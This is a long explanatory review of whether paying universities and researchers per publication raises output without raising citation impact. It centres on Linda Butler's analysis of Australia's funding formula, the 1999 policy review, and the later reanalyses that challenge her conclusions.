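# Evidence on whether paying for publication counts raises the volume of research but not its impact

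## How publications are paid for and how their impact is measured

Governments, universities and research institutes sometimes pay for research by the number of publications. A ministry may divide its research budget among universities partly according to how many papers their staff published, and a university may give its researchers a bonus for each article. In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) screened 30 countries and found that 11 had introduced government policies of this kind between 2000 and 2009. Others, including the United Kingdom, had done so earlier.

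A common claim about these payments is that they lead researchers to publish more papers, but that the additional papers have little impact. The best-known evidence comes from Australia's funding formula, and researchers have disputed it since 2017. The claim matters to anyone who treats a paper count as a sign of progress, whether to compare universities, judge how fast a new field is growing, or show donors that a programme has worked. A rising count is weak evidence of progress if money can push it up while the research stays as useful as it was, but stronger evidence if the extra papers are nearly as good as the old ones.

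### Three ways of paying

Under a funding formula, the government divides a fixed sum among institutions according to measures such as publications, students and research income. Some formulas weight publications, giving more points to those in outlets that the designers judge more selective. Franzoni and colleagues classify the schemes of Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand and Norway as funding formulas.

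When a government divides a fixed sum among universities according to how much they publish, one university can gain only at another's expense. Suppose the sum is 100 million euros and the universities together publish 10,000 papers, so that each paper brings in 10,000 euros. If every university then publishes 50% more, each paper brings in about 6,670 euros and every university receives the same amount as before. A university that published no more while the others grew would lose about a third of its money, so universities still have a reason to publish more even when none of them gains. Researchers may receive none of this money themselves. To raise their university's count, managers have to press staff to publish more or hire productive scientists from elsewhere, and hiring from another university in the same country adds nothing to the national count.

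A salary supplement raises a researcher's pay, for years or permanently, after their publication record passes an assessment. Franzoni and colleagues group such supplements with promotions that depend on publications. Their examples are Germany, where a reform allowed universities to link salaries to research performance, and Spain, where a national agency decides on tenure and promotion. The assessor can consider several years of work together, so researchers have reason to care how their whole record looks.

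A cash bonus also goes to an individual, but it is a one-time payment for a single paper, usually in a journal on an approved list, and does not depend on what later happens to the paper. For the 2000s, Franzoni and colleagues put the bonus at about 7.5% of salary in Turkey and at 5% or more in South Korea, where university payments could raise it above 20%. In China it varied by institute and could reach half of salary or more.

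### Measures of impact that can disagree

Studies in this literature nearly always measure impact by citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. Total impact is the number of citations to a whole body of papers, and average impact is the number per paper. Top-cited papers are those among the most cited in their field and year, for example the top 10%. Studies can report a group's top-cited papers as a number or as a share of its output. CWTS's *Indicators* (2025), the guide to Leiden University's ranking of universities, lists both for each threshold.

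Medical papers collect more citations than information science papers, and old papers more than new ones. Bibliometricians, who study research by counting publications and citations, therefore usually divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A normalised score of two means twice that average. For countries, the simplest such comparison is relative citation impact, which is the country's citations per paper divided by the world's. Some schemes and studies instead rank journals by average citations per paper and divide them into four equal groups, or quartiles. A paper in a quartile 1 (top) journal has passed that journal's selection, but other researchers may still ignore it.

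Different measures of impact can move in different directions. Suppose a group publishes 100 papers a year, averaging ten citations each, before a payment begins, and 150 a year, averaging eight, afterwards. Total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,200, but the average falls. If the original 100 papers are unchanged, the 50 extra papers average four citations each. If ten of the original papers were top-cited and none of the extra ones are, the number of top-cited papers stays the same, but their share falls from 10% to about 6.7%.

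| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication count | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Average impact | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Total impact | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Number of top-cited papers | 10 | 10 | none |
| Share of top-cited papers | 10% | 6.7% | −33% |

Total impact is average impact multiplied by the number of papers, and 0.8 times 1.5 is 1.2. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) points out that extra publications can reduce an average but never a total. In the example, extra papers that average more than zero but fewer than ten citations raise total impact while lowering average impact.

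The claim that paying for publications raises volume but not impact has several meanings, depending on how impact is measured. If impact means average citations per paper, the claim is that the extra papers are weaker than the old ones. This would not be surprising, since researchers presumably wrote up their best ideas before they were paid to publish more. If it means total citations, the claim is much stronger, since it requires that either the extra papers received no citations or the older kind of paper lost as many as the extra ones gained. If it means the number of top-cited papers, the claim is that the payment produced no additional outstanding work. Relative citation impact depends partly on other countries. If a country's average rises from eight citations to nine while the world's rises from eight to ten, its relative impact falls from 1.0 to 0.9, even though other researchers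 now cite its papers more.

Averages can also mislead because a few papers collect most of the citations. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* gives the example of a unit whose five papers have 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations. The average is six, but it would be four without the most-cited paper. Counting top-cited papers is a common remedy, though for a small group that number also varies by chance.

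Bibliometricians disagree about which measure of research performance to use. Abramo and D'Angelo (2016), in *A farewell to the MNCS and like size-independent indicators*, reject averages as measures of performance. They compare two universities with the same staff and money. One publishes 100 articles with ten citations each, and the other publishes 200, half with ten citations and half with five. The second university's average citations per article are 25% lower, but its total citations are 50% higher. Abramo and D'Angelo consider it clearly the better performer because it produced more with the same resources. They also ranked over 36,000 Italian professors by a productivity measure that combines volume with impact. When they ranked the same professors by average normalised citations, 42.7% of the top quarter fell out of it. One chemist with 70 papers ranked 6th of 187 in his field on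 productivity but 167th on the average.

Thelwall (2016), in *Not Dead, Just Resting*, accepted their logic but not their conclusion. He agreed that citations per researcher would be a better measure if researchers could be counted properly, but argued that in Britain they can't be. A lecturer's contract may leave anything from none to all of the working week for research, and universities could relabel research time as "scholarly activity" once the figure mattered. In his view, an average that correlates with expert judgement still provides some information, so long as experts make the final judgement.

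The argument for judging a payment scheme by totals holds only to the extent that resources are equal. A formula that divides a fixed sum comes close to meeting this condition. But a bonus scheme often brings in new money, and every extra paper takes up the time of editors, referees and readers, so the higher total uses more resources.

A university's publication count depends on how co-authored papers are credited. Under full counting, every university with an author on a paper gets credit for a whole paper. Under fractional counting, which CWTS prefers for its impact measures, a university with two of a paper's five authors gets credit for 0.4 of a paper. Schemes that use full counting let institutions raise their counts by sharing authorship more widely, without anyone writing an additional paper.

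### Why paying for papers might harm them

The main theoretical reason to expect harm comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying for one task affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention among tasks. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality, and a school that pays teachers by test scores may get more drilling in basic skills and less teaching of creative thinking.

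Applied to research, the argument runs as follows. A researcher divides effort between producing papers, which the employer can count, and careful work, such as checking a result again or pursuing an idea that may fail, which the employer cannot. The employer pays a rate α for effort on papers and nothing for careful work. The researcher then puts effort into papers until the personal cost of a little more equals α. Each added unit of that effort changes the amount of careful work by −C₁₂/C₂₂. Here C₁₂ is how much effort on papers raises the cost of further careful work, and C₂₂ is how steeply careful work gets costlier as the researcher does more of it. If the employer values another unit of effort on papers at B₁ and another unit of careful work at B₂, and measures papers without error, the best rate is

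α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

Suppose careful work is worth twice as much as effort on papers, so that B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is zero. The employer should pay a fixed salary even though papers are valuable and easy to count. If the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is 2, which is more than the papers are worth in themselves. (In the full version of the formula, Holmstrom and Milgrom divide by a term that lowers the rate when measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.)

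The theory predicts harm only if the tasks compete, so that effort on one makes the other harder. If researchers can move effort freely between tasks, any payment per paper draws all of it to papers. If the tasks help each other, the prediction reverses. This is plausible in research, where writing up a result often exposes its errors and a scientist who tries more ideas may find more good ones. The theory also assumes that researchers do some careful work without being paid for it, out of interest or pride, since otherwise there would be none to lose. Finally, it assumes that quality isn't measured. Weighted counts and assessors are attempts to measure it, so the design of a payment scheme should affect the outcome.

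Average citation counts cannot show by themselves whether payment has damaged work that researchers would have done anyway. In the example above, the 150 papers averaging eight citations could be 100 papers as good as before plus 50 weaker ones, or 150 papers that all received a little less care. Payment has harmed the original work only in the second case. The number of top-cited papers offers a clue, because it should hold steady if payment merely added weaker papers and probably fall if researchers put less effort into their best ones.

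### When a payment counts as the cause

To show that the payment caused a change in output, researchers need to establish that the payment came first, that output rose more where the payment applied than where it did not, and that no other cause explains the change.

Even the order of events can be hard to establish. Universities hear about a new formula before it takes effect and may respond early, while some pass the pressure on to their departments only years later. Citations take years to accumulate, so a fall in impact may show up long after its cause. Other causes are even harder to rule out. Paper counts also rise when a country hires more scientists, trains more doctoral students, spends more on research or collaborates more abroad, and when a citation database adds journals. Franzoni and colleagues controlled for research spending and lasting differences between countries, but said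 they still could not test for causality, partly because governments may have made other changes alongside the payments.

A control group of comparable researchers who were not offered the payment helps separate its effect from other causes. Suppose papers from universities under a new formula rise by 50% over ten years. If papers from government laboratories outside the formula rise by 40% over the same years, most of the growth probably had some other source, and the formula could explain only the remaining ten percentage points. The same comparison applies to impact, since if average citations fall at the universities, they may have fallen in the laboratories too. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the formula, and it is weaker if university and laboratory scientists write papers together or change employers. The most useful cases are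 natural experiments, in which a change made for other reasons, such as a new policy, affects some researchers but not others.

### What citations miss

Even a sound causal estimate of the effect on citations would not measure the effect on research quality. *Science of science* (2022) describes research quality as unobservable and citations as only a proxy for it. *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality* (Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, 2019) reviewed evidence that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limits, but found no evidence that they reflect a study's soundness, originality or value to society.

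Authors may cite a paper to give background, to refute a claim, or to acknowledge a friend or an editor, so citation counts are an imperfect measure of impact. Much of the random error should average out across a whole country's papers, but averaging does not remove a bias that affects all the papers at once. For example, colleagues may cite each other more once citations bring rewards.

The largest test of citations against expert opinion comes from Britain's national research assessment, in which panels score articles for originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, compared the scores of 87,739 articles with their normalised citations. The correlation was positive in every field but ranged from 0.1, close to no relation, to 0.5. No field had a citation level above which every article was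 excellent, so even a list of top-cited papers contains some ordinary ones. The panels' scores are also imperfect, since each assessor had about 370 outputs to score in roughly a year. In addition, 11 of the 34 panels could consult citation data when two assessors disagreed, which may have raised the correlation slightly. Each researcher submitted between one and five outputs from seven years, presumably the best ones, so the test covers few of the marginal papers that a payment for volume would add.

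Some good work attracts few citations because of what it achieves. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that an uncited study can have value when it disproves earlier results and so closes a line of enquiry, or when it leads to a medical cure or better professional practice. If a payment led to more such papers, they would add to the volume of research but not to its impact as measured by citations.

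## Australia's funding formula and Linda Butler's analysis

Much of the evidence on Australia comes from one researcher, Linda Butler, who studied research output at the Australian National University. She gave the fullest account of the formula and its effects in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (Butler, 2004), a chapter in the *Handbook of Quantitative Science and Technology Research*.

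### How publications entered the formula

The Australian government funded university research in two ways. Two research councils awarded project grants after peer review, and the education department paid each university a block grant, earmarking about 5% of it for research and research training. From the start of the 1990s, the department divided the earmarked part by formula, at first based only on how much outside money each university had earned.

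Australian universities began sending the government lists of their publications in 1993. In 1995 the government added publication counts and research student numbers to its funding formula. The largest sum it divided this way was the Research Quantum. It shared out postgraduate scholarships using a similar formula that gave more weight to students.

After a review in 1999, the government relied much more heavily on formulas. It merged the Research Quantum, worth A$223 million, with A$31 million of small project grants, according to *Indicative value of HDR students in the new funding model* (2000), a paper by CAPA, the national association of postgraduate students. The merged fund became the Institutional Grants Scheme. A new Research Training Scheme was larger than the other formula-driven funds put together. Butler estimated that the money distributed by formula nearly trebled from 2001,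 though the government was only dividing existing funds differently.

| Year | Scheme | Total (A$ million) | Weight on publications | Weight on research students | Weight on research income | Money for publications (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Research Quantum | 218.6 | 12.5% | 5% | 82.5% | 27.3 |
| 1996 | Postgraduate awards | 91.7 | 5.3% | 60% | 34.7% | 4.8 |
| 2000 | Research Quantum | 223.0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 22.3 |
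| 2000 | Postgraduate awards | 96.2 | 4.4% | 60% | 35.6% | 4.3 |
| 2002 | Institutional Grants Scheme | 271.3 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 27.1 |
| 2002 | Postgraduate awards | 102.0 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10.2 |
| 2002 | Research Training Scheme | 515.6 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 51.6 |

Publications never had more than an eighth of the weight in these schemes, and research income counted for far more in the Research Quantum. But universities had more control over their publication counts than over their grant income, because they could press staff to write more papers.

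### What one publication was worth

Universities soon worked out what each publication earned them by dividing the money for publications by the number of publication units all universities had reported. A journal article, book chapter or conference paper counted as one unit, and in the later years a book counted as five.

| Funding year | Money for publications (A$ million) | Units reported by all universities | Value of one unit |
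|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 32.1 | 42,259 | A$761 |
| 2000 | 26.6 | 24,390 | A$1,089 |
| 2002 | 88.9 | 26,877 | A$3,307 |

Between 1996 and 2000 the money fell by 17%, but the number of units fell by 42%, so each unit was worth more. The number of units fell because the department, after auditing a sample of the universities' lists, cut the kinds of publication it accepted from 22 for 1994 to four: books, book chapters, refereed journal articles and refereed conference papers. Between 2000 and 2002 the value of a unit tripled because the government allocated more than three times as much money on the basis of publication counts.

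The sum was fixed each year, however much the universities published. Using the 2002 figures, suppose one university goes from 1,000 units to 1,100 while the others' totals stay the same. The national total rises to 26,977 units, and the value of each unit falls slightly, to about A$3,295. The university receives A$3.62 million instead of A$3.31 million, and its gain of about A$317,000 comes entirely from the other universities.

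If every university publishes 10% more, the value of a unit falls to about A$3,007 and each university receives what it did before. But a university that stayed at 1,000 units while the others grew by 10% would lose about A$290,000. The national count rose by 10% between the 2000 and 2002 calculations. If the government had kept the sum at its 2000 level, the value of a unit would have dropped from A$1,089 to about A$990.

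The government paid this money to universities, but Butler reported in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003) that many passed it on to the departments, or even the individuals, whose publications had earned it. This brought the incentive much closer to the people writing the papers. In *Higher Education at the Crossroads* (2002), a submission to a government review, Butler called the practice "totally inappropriate" because the government had designed the formula for the university sector as a whole.

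### Where the additional papers appeared

Butler expected universities to publish more under this formula and to place the extra papers in journals that were easier to get into. An article in *Nature* and one in an obscure refereed journal earned a university the same amount.

She tested this with the Science Citation Index, a database of scientific journals compiled by the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI). For each five-year window from 1981–85 to 1996–2000, she calculated the average citations per paper in each journal and divided the journals into quartiles by that average, so a journal could change quartile from one window to the next. She then measured what share of the world's papers in each quartile came from Australian universities. Using shares removes the effect of the database's own growth.

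Until 1989–93 the universities' shares hardly changed, except for some growth in quartile 3. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000 they rose in every quartile, but by very different amounts:

- Quartile 1 (the most cited journals): 28%
- Quartile 2: 15%
- Quartile 3: 55%
- Quartile 4 (the least cited journals): 100%

The number of indexed papers from all universities went from 37,721 in 1988–92 to 60,014 in 1996–2000.

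Average impact can fall even though output grew in every quartile, because papers in the less cited journals become a larger share of the total. The example below uses invented starting figures and Butler's growth rates, and assumes that papers in each quartile are cited as often as before.

| Journal quartile | Citations per paper | Papers before | Papers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 400 | 512 |
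| 2 | 4 | 300 | 345 |
| 3 | 2 | 200 | 310 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| All papers | 4.9 before, 4.6 after | 1,000 | 1,367 |

Total citations rise 28%, from 4,900 to 6,296, while the average falls 6%. The size of the fall depends on the starting mix, and would have been 11% if the universities had begun with 250 papers in each quartile.

Butler's percentages are sensitive to the choice of starting years. Her 2002 submission started from 1990–94 instead of 1989–93 and found increases of 24%, 19%, 43% and 67% across the four quartiles. Although the two starting windows share four years, the increase for quartile 4 dropped from 100% to 67%. The quartiles rank in the same order in both versions. She also reported that the underlying share for quartile 4 rose from about 0.8% of the world's papers in those journals to 1.3%, which is a large increase in proportion but a small one in absolute terms.

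Some of the increase may also come from papers that researchers would have written anyway. The government's auditors accepted any journal indexed by ISI as refereed, but universities had to prove that other journals were refereed. Butler noted that Australian academics came to favour indexed journals as a result. If a researcher moved a paper from an unindexed journal to an indexed one with few citations, the Science Citation Index would gain a paper even though the researcher had written no more. Butler's data cannot separate such moves from real growth.

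### Whether the formula was the cause

Butler tried to rule out the main alternative explanations for the increase in output. In 1988 the government had abolished the separate categories of institutes of technology and colleges of advanced education, and many of these institutions became universities. This would have raised the sector's output under any formula, but Butler found that the new universities accounted for less than a third of the increase. Staff numbers had also grown, but no faster than before the publications collection began.

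Butler's main comparison was with research organisations outside the formula. She repeated the quartile analysis for hospitals, government research agencies and the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. None had a turning point around 1989–93. CSIRO's share of world papers declined, although it published about as many as before. The hospitals' share of papers in quartile 1 journals rose steadily over the twenty years, and their share in quartile 4 rose but stayed very low. The government agencies' shares in both quartiles were roughly steady.

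This comparison is the strongest part of her case, though it does not rule out other causes specific to universities, such as the 1988 reforms. The comparison groups also faced their own pressures, as when CSIRO had to raise a growing share of its costs from outside. These groups wrote many papers jointly with university staff, which would make any effect of the formula look smaller.

The formula covered every subject, so Butler expected similar changes in all of them. She compared two periods of equal length, one before and one after the collection began. The table gives the percentage change in Australian universities' share of world papers in the most and least cited journals.

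| Field | Quartile 1, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Quartile 4, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Quartile 1, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 | Quartile 4, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical sciences | −13 | 14 | 1 | 77 |
| Physical sciences | −8 | −32 | 42 | 85 |
| Chemical sciences | −20 | 13 | 24 | 137 |
| Earth sciences | 7 | 19 | 4 | 88 |
| Biological sciences | −7 | −17 | 18 | 74 |
| Engineering and technology | −10 | −1 | 37 | 117 |
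| Agricultural, veterinary and environmental | −16 | −21 | 14 | 144 |
| Medical and health sciences | 0 | 29 | 22 | 82 |
| Social sciences | 4 | −25 | 13 | 65 |

Universities' share of papers in quartile 4 journals rose in all nine fields in the later period, by between 65% and 144%, after falling in five of them in the earlier one. The evidence from quartile 3 is weaker, because the universities' share there was already growing before anyone collected publication counts, by 137% in the physical sciences and 78% in agriculture.

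In the later period, the physical sciences' share of papers in the most cited journals rose by 42%, more than in any other field. Butler checked whether Australia's strength in astronomy or the movement of Australian journals between quartiles could explain the increase, and neither did. A formula that rewarded every article equally therefore did not stop physicists from publishing more in the most cited journals.

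The results also varied between universities, although all of them faced the same price per unit. Butler analysed 28 institutions with at least 100 indexed papers in 1988–92. Output grew faster after the collection began than before at 24 of them. Of these, 15 grew most in quartile 4, four in quartile 3, four in quartile 2, and one, James Cook University, in quartile 1. The University of Adelaide raised its share in quartile 1 by 23% and in quartile 4 by 206%, while the University of Sydney grew much more evenly, by 51% and 93%.

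Butler attributes these differences to researchers responding to more than one signal. Grant committees, promotion panels and colleagues have their own standards, which may conflict with a rule that counts every article alike. Managers at some universities may also have applied the formula internally while others did not. The differences make it hard to describe the Australian result as a uniform response to A$761 or A$3,307 per paper.

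The paper counts for the eight large research universities in 1988–92 add up to 42,182, more than the 37,721 for the whole sector. This suggests full counting, in which a joint paper counts once for each university involved, so some of the growth at individual universities may reflect more co-authorship. The sector total is more reliable because it appears to count each joint paper only once.

As further evidence of a causal link, Butler cited Spain, where publications had also risen after the country introduced a salary supplement for individual researchers.

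### Australia's position among eleven countries

The quartile analysis describes the journals in which Australians published. Butler used relative citation impact to measure how often other researchers cited the papers themselves. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, describe her version as a country's share of world citations divided by its share of world publications. This equals the country's citations per paper divided by the world average.

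In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index had risen by 25% in a decade. Its relative citation impact, however, had fallen from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and the gap to ninth place was still widening. In most of the other ten countries (Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), relative impact had improved as publication share grew, according to Gareev and Peker. Butler attributed Australia's decline to its articles appearing in lower-impact journals.

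The formula could not have started Australia's decline. Australia fell from sixth place to tenth between 1988 and 1993, but the government began counting publications in the formula only in 1995, and the collection of publication lists began only at the end of the fall. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, which summarizes an earlier report by Butler for the Australian Academy of Science, places the loss of citations in the second half of the 1980s. According to the summary, citations then rose in line with publications during the 1990s without making up the earlier loss. The formula could have contributed to the widening gap after 1993, and it could have kept Australia from recovering.

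In 2003, Butler named an "increased culture of evaluation" as the apparent driving force. This included the government's formula and also universities' use of publication counts to distribute money internally. Some universities had adopted such rules well before the government did. Her main evidence for this broader explanation was a comparison of two universities, which her 2002 submission calls X and Y. Both had large medical schools and a broad range of subjects, and neither had been much affected by the mergers of the late 1980s.

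In the late 1980s University X began distributing a large part of its research funds by a formula in which publication counts were a major component. The formula had more categories than the government's and different weights for different fields, but it still measured quantity. University Y instead put extra resources into chosen disciplines and recruited promising young researchers to them. It also allocated some of its funds by publication counts, but University X allocated four times as large a proportion this way.

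Butler compared the impact of the journals in which the two universities published. At Y, journal impact stayed below 80% of the world average until the end of the 1980s and then improved markedly. At X, it fell faster and for longer than in the sector as a whole, then partly recovered.

The comparison suggests that counting publications was not the only way for a university to raise its research profile, and perhaps not a good one. But it is weak evidence about the effect of counting. University Y increased its research-only staff by 113% between 1988 and 2000, compared with 46% at X, and this hiring could have raised Y's impact even if both universities had treated publication counts the same way. The decline at X also began from a peak in 1985, before it introduced its formula.

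### Why the measure survived the 1999 review

The government had come to doubt the publication count before Butler published these results. In June 1999 the education minister, David Kemp, issued a discussion paper, *New knowledge, new opportunities* (Kemp, 1999). In the passage Butler quotes, he wrote that counting publications had probably raised their volume "at the expense of quality". He also cited the cost of collecting the data and doubts about its reliability. He proposed to drop publications from all future formulas, and to base 60% of the institutional research grant on student load and 40% on external funding.

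The Australian Academy of Science's *Response—Discussion Paper on Higher Education Research and Research Training* (1999) also objected that neither component of the replacement involved a judgement of research quality. The academy wanted expert panels to assess each department every five years, as a cheaper version of Britain's national research assessment.

The Australian Vice-Chancellors' Committee, which represented the universities, wanted to keep publications in the funding formula. It argued that they were "the only measure able to fulfil all the requirements" for a formula covering the whole sector. Hinde (1999), in *Aussies try to sidestep pommy 'pitfalls'*, reported that the committee also wanted a specific measure of quality, weighted at up to 20%. It suggested either a credible audit of publications or a periodic evaluation of selected work on the British model.

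Many universities also had money at stake. Publications nominally accounted for 10% of the Research Quantum in 1999, but more than half of the universities received a larger share of their allocation through them. Five received more than 20% this way, and another received more than 40%. These were mostly smaller institutions, which won few grants and so depended more on their papers. The older research-intensive universities received 10% or less. Dropping publications from the formula would therefore have moved money from weaker universities to stronger ones, regardless of its effect on quality.

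The policy statement that followed on 22 December, *Knowledge and innovation* (Kemp, 1999), dropped the proposal to remove publications. Butler attributes the change to submissions from the vice-chancellors and others. The discussion paper had met resistance on other points too. CAPA's *Analysis of the Research White Paper* (2000) describes modelling by consultants and universities which suggested that the whole package would give some institutions windfalls and cost others large sums. The government also abandoned or altered several of its other proposals.

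The review began with a plan to abolish the publication count, but the government kept it without adding the quality measure that the vice-chancellors had suggested. The funding that depended on the count rose from A$26.6 million in 2000 to A$88.9 million in 2002.

The argument resumed in 2002, when the government reviewed higher education again and asked universities whether to remove the count or add measures of quality to it. In her June submission, Butler urged the government to drop the count immediately and pay universities the average of their last three years' allocations until researchers had tested an alternative. In September, the Australian Academy of Science's *Response—The funding of research and research training in Australian universities* (2002) endorsed her explanation of the Australian figures and called the count "discredited".

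Most universities again preferred to keep the publication component. Some were open to a quality measure in principle, but Butler found that few knew of any beyond journal impact factors and total citations. Central Queensland University complained that collecting and checking the data cost it more than the publications earned. By November Butler was more cautious, and O'Neill (2002), in *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, reported her warning that removing the component without careful thought could cause as much trouble as keeping it.

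The government stopped counting publications in its research block grants from 2017, according to Creative Matters' *Student Completions And Research Income Drivers Of New Research Block Grant Arrangements* (2016). It had counted them for more than twenty years. In *Perverse effects of output based research funding*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) extended Butler's analysis with longer time series and rejected her conclusion that the impact of Australian research had declined.

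## The dispute over what the Australian data show

Butler and her critics agree that Australia's share of the world's papers rose during the 1990s, but they disagree about whether Australian research lost impact and whether the funding formula contributed to any loss. Much of the argument is about dates, because Australia fell in Butler's ranking of countries before the government added publications to its formula.

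### A fall that began before the payments

Butler had helped to raise concerns about Australian citations before universities earned any money for publishing. In 1993 *Science Watch*, a journal produced by ISI, reported a decline in the impact of Australian papers, and in 1994 Butler and her colleague Paul Bourke examined it in a monograph, *A Crisis for Australian Science?*. The Bureau of Industry Economics, a government research centre, then reassessed their work in *Australian Science* (1996), in which Ralph Lattimore and John Revesz compared 79 countries using ISI's records of papers published from 1981 to 1994. The table gives some of their figures for Australia, counting all citations up to 1994.

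| Year of publication | Share of world papers | Share of world citations | Relative citation impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2.13% | 2.15% | 1.01 |
| 1986 | 2.15% | 2.14% | 1.00 |
| 1987 | 2.13% | 2.00% | 0.94 |
| 1988 | 2.08% | 2.11% | 1.01 |
| 1989 | 2.11% | 1.97% | 0.94 |
| 1990 | 2.09% | 1.85% | 0.89 |
| 1991 | 2.09% | 1.83% | 0.88 |
| 1992 | 2.09% | 1.83% | 0.88 |
| 1993 | 2.19% | 1.93% | 0.88 |

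Relative citation impact varies from year to year, as 1987 and 1988 show, but its average fell 11%, from 0.99 in 1985–88 to 0.88 in 1990–93, with nearly all of the fall complete by 1990. The Bureau dismissed the higher figure for 1994, 0.95, as an illusion because papers in English collect their first citations sooner.

Australia's share of world papers barely changed during the fall and began to rise only in 1993. If a surge of weak papers had lowered the average, the share should have risen at the same time. Australian scientists did increase their output by nearly 40% between 1988 and 1994, and the Bureau noticed that Australian citations per paper almost stopped growing at about the time this expansion began. But the world's output was growing nearly as fast, at 4.3% a year from 1987 to 1994 against Australia's 4.9%.

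The decline was relative to other countries. Researchers cited Australian papers somewhat more often in the early 1990s than in the early 1980s, but the world average rose faster. Between 1981–85 and 1990–94 Australia dropped from 9th to 16th of the 79 countries, partly because Germany, Finland and France improved and passed it. Denmark, Norway and Sweden lost ground at the same rate as Australia, just under 1% a year, and none of them paid universities by publication count at the time.

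Relative impact did fall in more scientific fields in Australia than in the average country, 15 of 20 compared with nine. It fell most in immunology and chemistry, and rose in astrophysics and engineering. Such a broad decline suggests a cause that affected the whole research system. A funding formula could have been that cause if it had started early enough.

### The Bureau's search for a cause

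The Bureau of Industry Economics considered twelve possible explanations, many of them taken from Bourke and Butler, but payment for publications was not among them.

The Bureau could largely reject several explanations for the decline. A shift towards fields in which Australia was weak explained little, because relative impact in 1990–94 would have been 0.878 instead of 0.867 if the mix of fields had stayed the same. The scientific workforce ages too slowly for ageing to have caused an abrupt fall. The universities created in the late 1980s published too little to explain the decline, at about 0.6 indexed papers per researcher compared with 5.2 at the older ones. The decline also appeared to have started before the reform that created them.

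Another idea was that public laboratories had moved towards applied research, which other scientists cite less. But citations per paper at CSIRO rose by around 20% between 1981–85 and 1988–92, roughly double the increase for Australia as a whole. This matters for Butler's later argument, which used CSIRO, hospitals and government agencies as comparison groups. CSIRO's citations per paper were already rising faster than the country's before the government paid for publications, so CSIRO and the universities apparently did not have parallel trends in impact.

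Some evidence supported convergence between countries as an explanation for Australia's decline. Countries that started with low impact tended to improve faster, so Australia, which started fairly high, might be expected to slip. A simple model of this pattern predicted a decline of 0.7% a year, close to the actual 0.9%. But the model explained only about 5% of the variation between countries, and many other scientifically advanced countries had not slipped in the same way. The Bureau had too little evidence to judge some other explanations, such as an exodus of good researchers.

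It also fitted a statistical model to 145 observations of OECD countries in different years:

relative impact = 0.43 + 3.8H + 1.42G + 0.91B + 0.53P

Here H, G and B are research spending per person by higher education, government and others (mainly business), in thousands of 1985 US dollars. P is the number of papers per scientist or engineer. An extra ten dollars per person spent on university research goes with a rise of 0.038 in relative impact.

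Between 1981 and 1990, papers per researcher in Australia fell from 0.43 to 0.30, which lowers the model's predicted impact by 0.07. Falling government spending lowers it by another 0.017, while rising business and university spending raises it by 0.037, leaving a net predicted fall of 0.05. The Bureau concluded that the model explained most of the decline, but impact fell by 0.098 in the Bureau's own annual figures, about twice the predicted amount.

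Across the countries in the model, impact was higher where researchers published more papers each, which is evidence against the assumption that researchers who publish more must publish weaker work. The Bureau thought that a growing research system takes in less talented people, who publish less and attract fewer citations. If so, Australia's impact fell in the 1980s because its research workforce was expanding, and its researchers were publishing fewer papers each when the fall began. But the relationship between output and impact is only a correlation across countries, so it cannot predict what researchers do when someone starts paying them for papers.

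### Whether the decline was real

Lattimore and Revesz also considered whether the fall might come from counting citations too soon. If Australian papers eventually collect as many citations as before but take slightly longer, a count made a few years after publication would make recent papers look worse than older ones.

To test the idea they described the citations a paper has collected v years after publication as

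citations = exp(α − β/v + φ/v²),

where α sets the eventual total and β and φ set how quickly the paper approaches it. They kept α constant and let β grow by 0.5% a year for Australian papers. This is a small change. Fourteen years after publication, a paper from 1981 has 14.66 citations and one from 1994 has 14.25, and both are heading for about 22. Yet relative citation impact, measured in five-year windows, fell from 0.980 in 1981–85 to 0.905 in 1990–94.

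The Bureau of Industry Economics considered this theoretically possible but not especially likely. It lacked the data to check whether Australian papers were taking longer to collect citations.

The simulated decline also has a different shape from the real one. It falls steadily from the first window to the last, whereas the actual figure stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 until 1986–90 and then dropped to 0.87 over the next four windows. In the annual figures, the simulated decline gets steeper every year up to 1993, but the real one levelled off after 1990. Slower citation could explain part of the fall, but it does not easily explain why the fall was so sudden.

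### The 2017 reanalysis

In *Perverse effects of output based research funding* (2017), van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström followed Australian papers over a much longer period than Butler had and concluded that the data contradicted her. They also tried to reconstruct her original data and found little evidence there of a decline in impact. According to their analysis, Australia's share of output and the quality of its research both rose after the government introduced evaluation and performance-based funding, so total impact rose greatly. They added that if paying for output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

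According to Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, Butler's critics had two advantages over her: they had more years of data, and they used impact indicators for individual articles. They objected that she had studied a period too early to show what the policy did.

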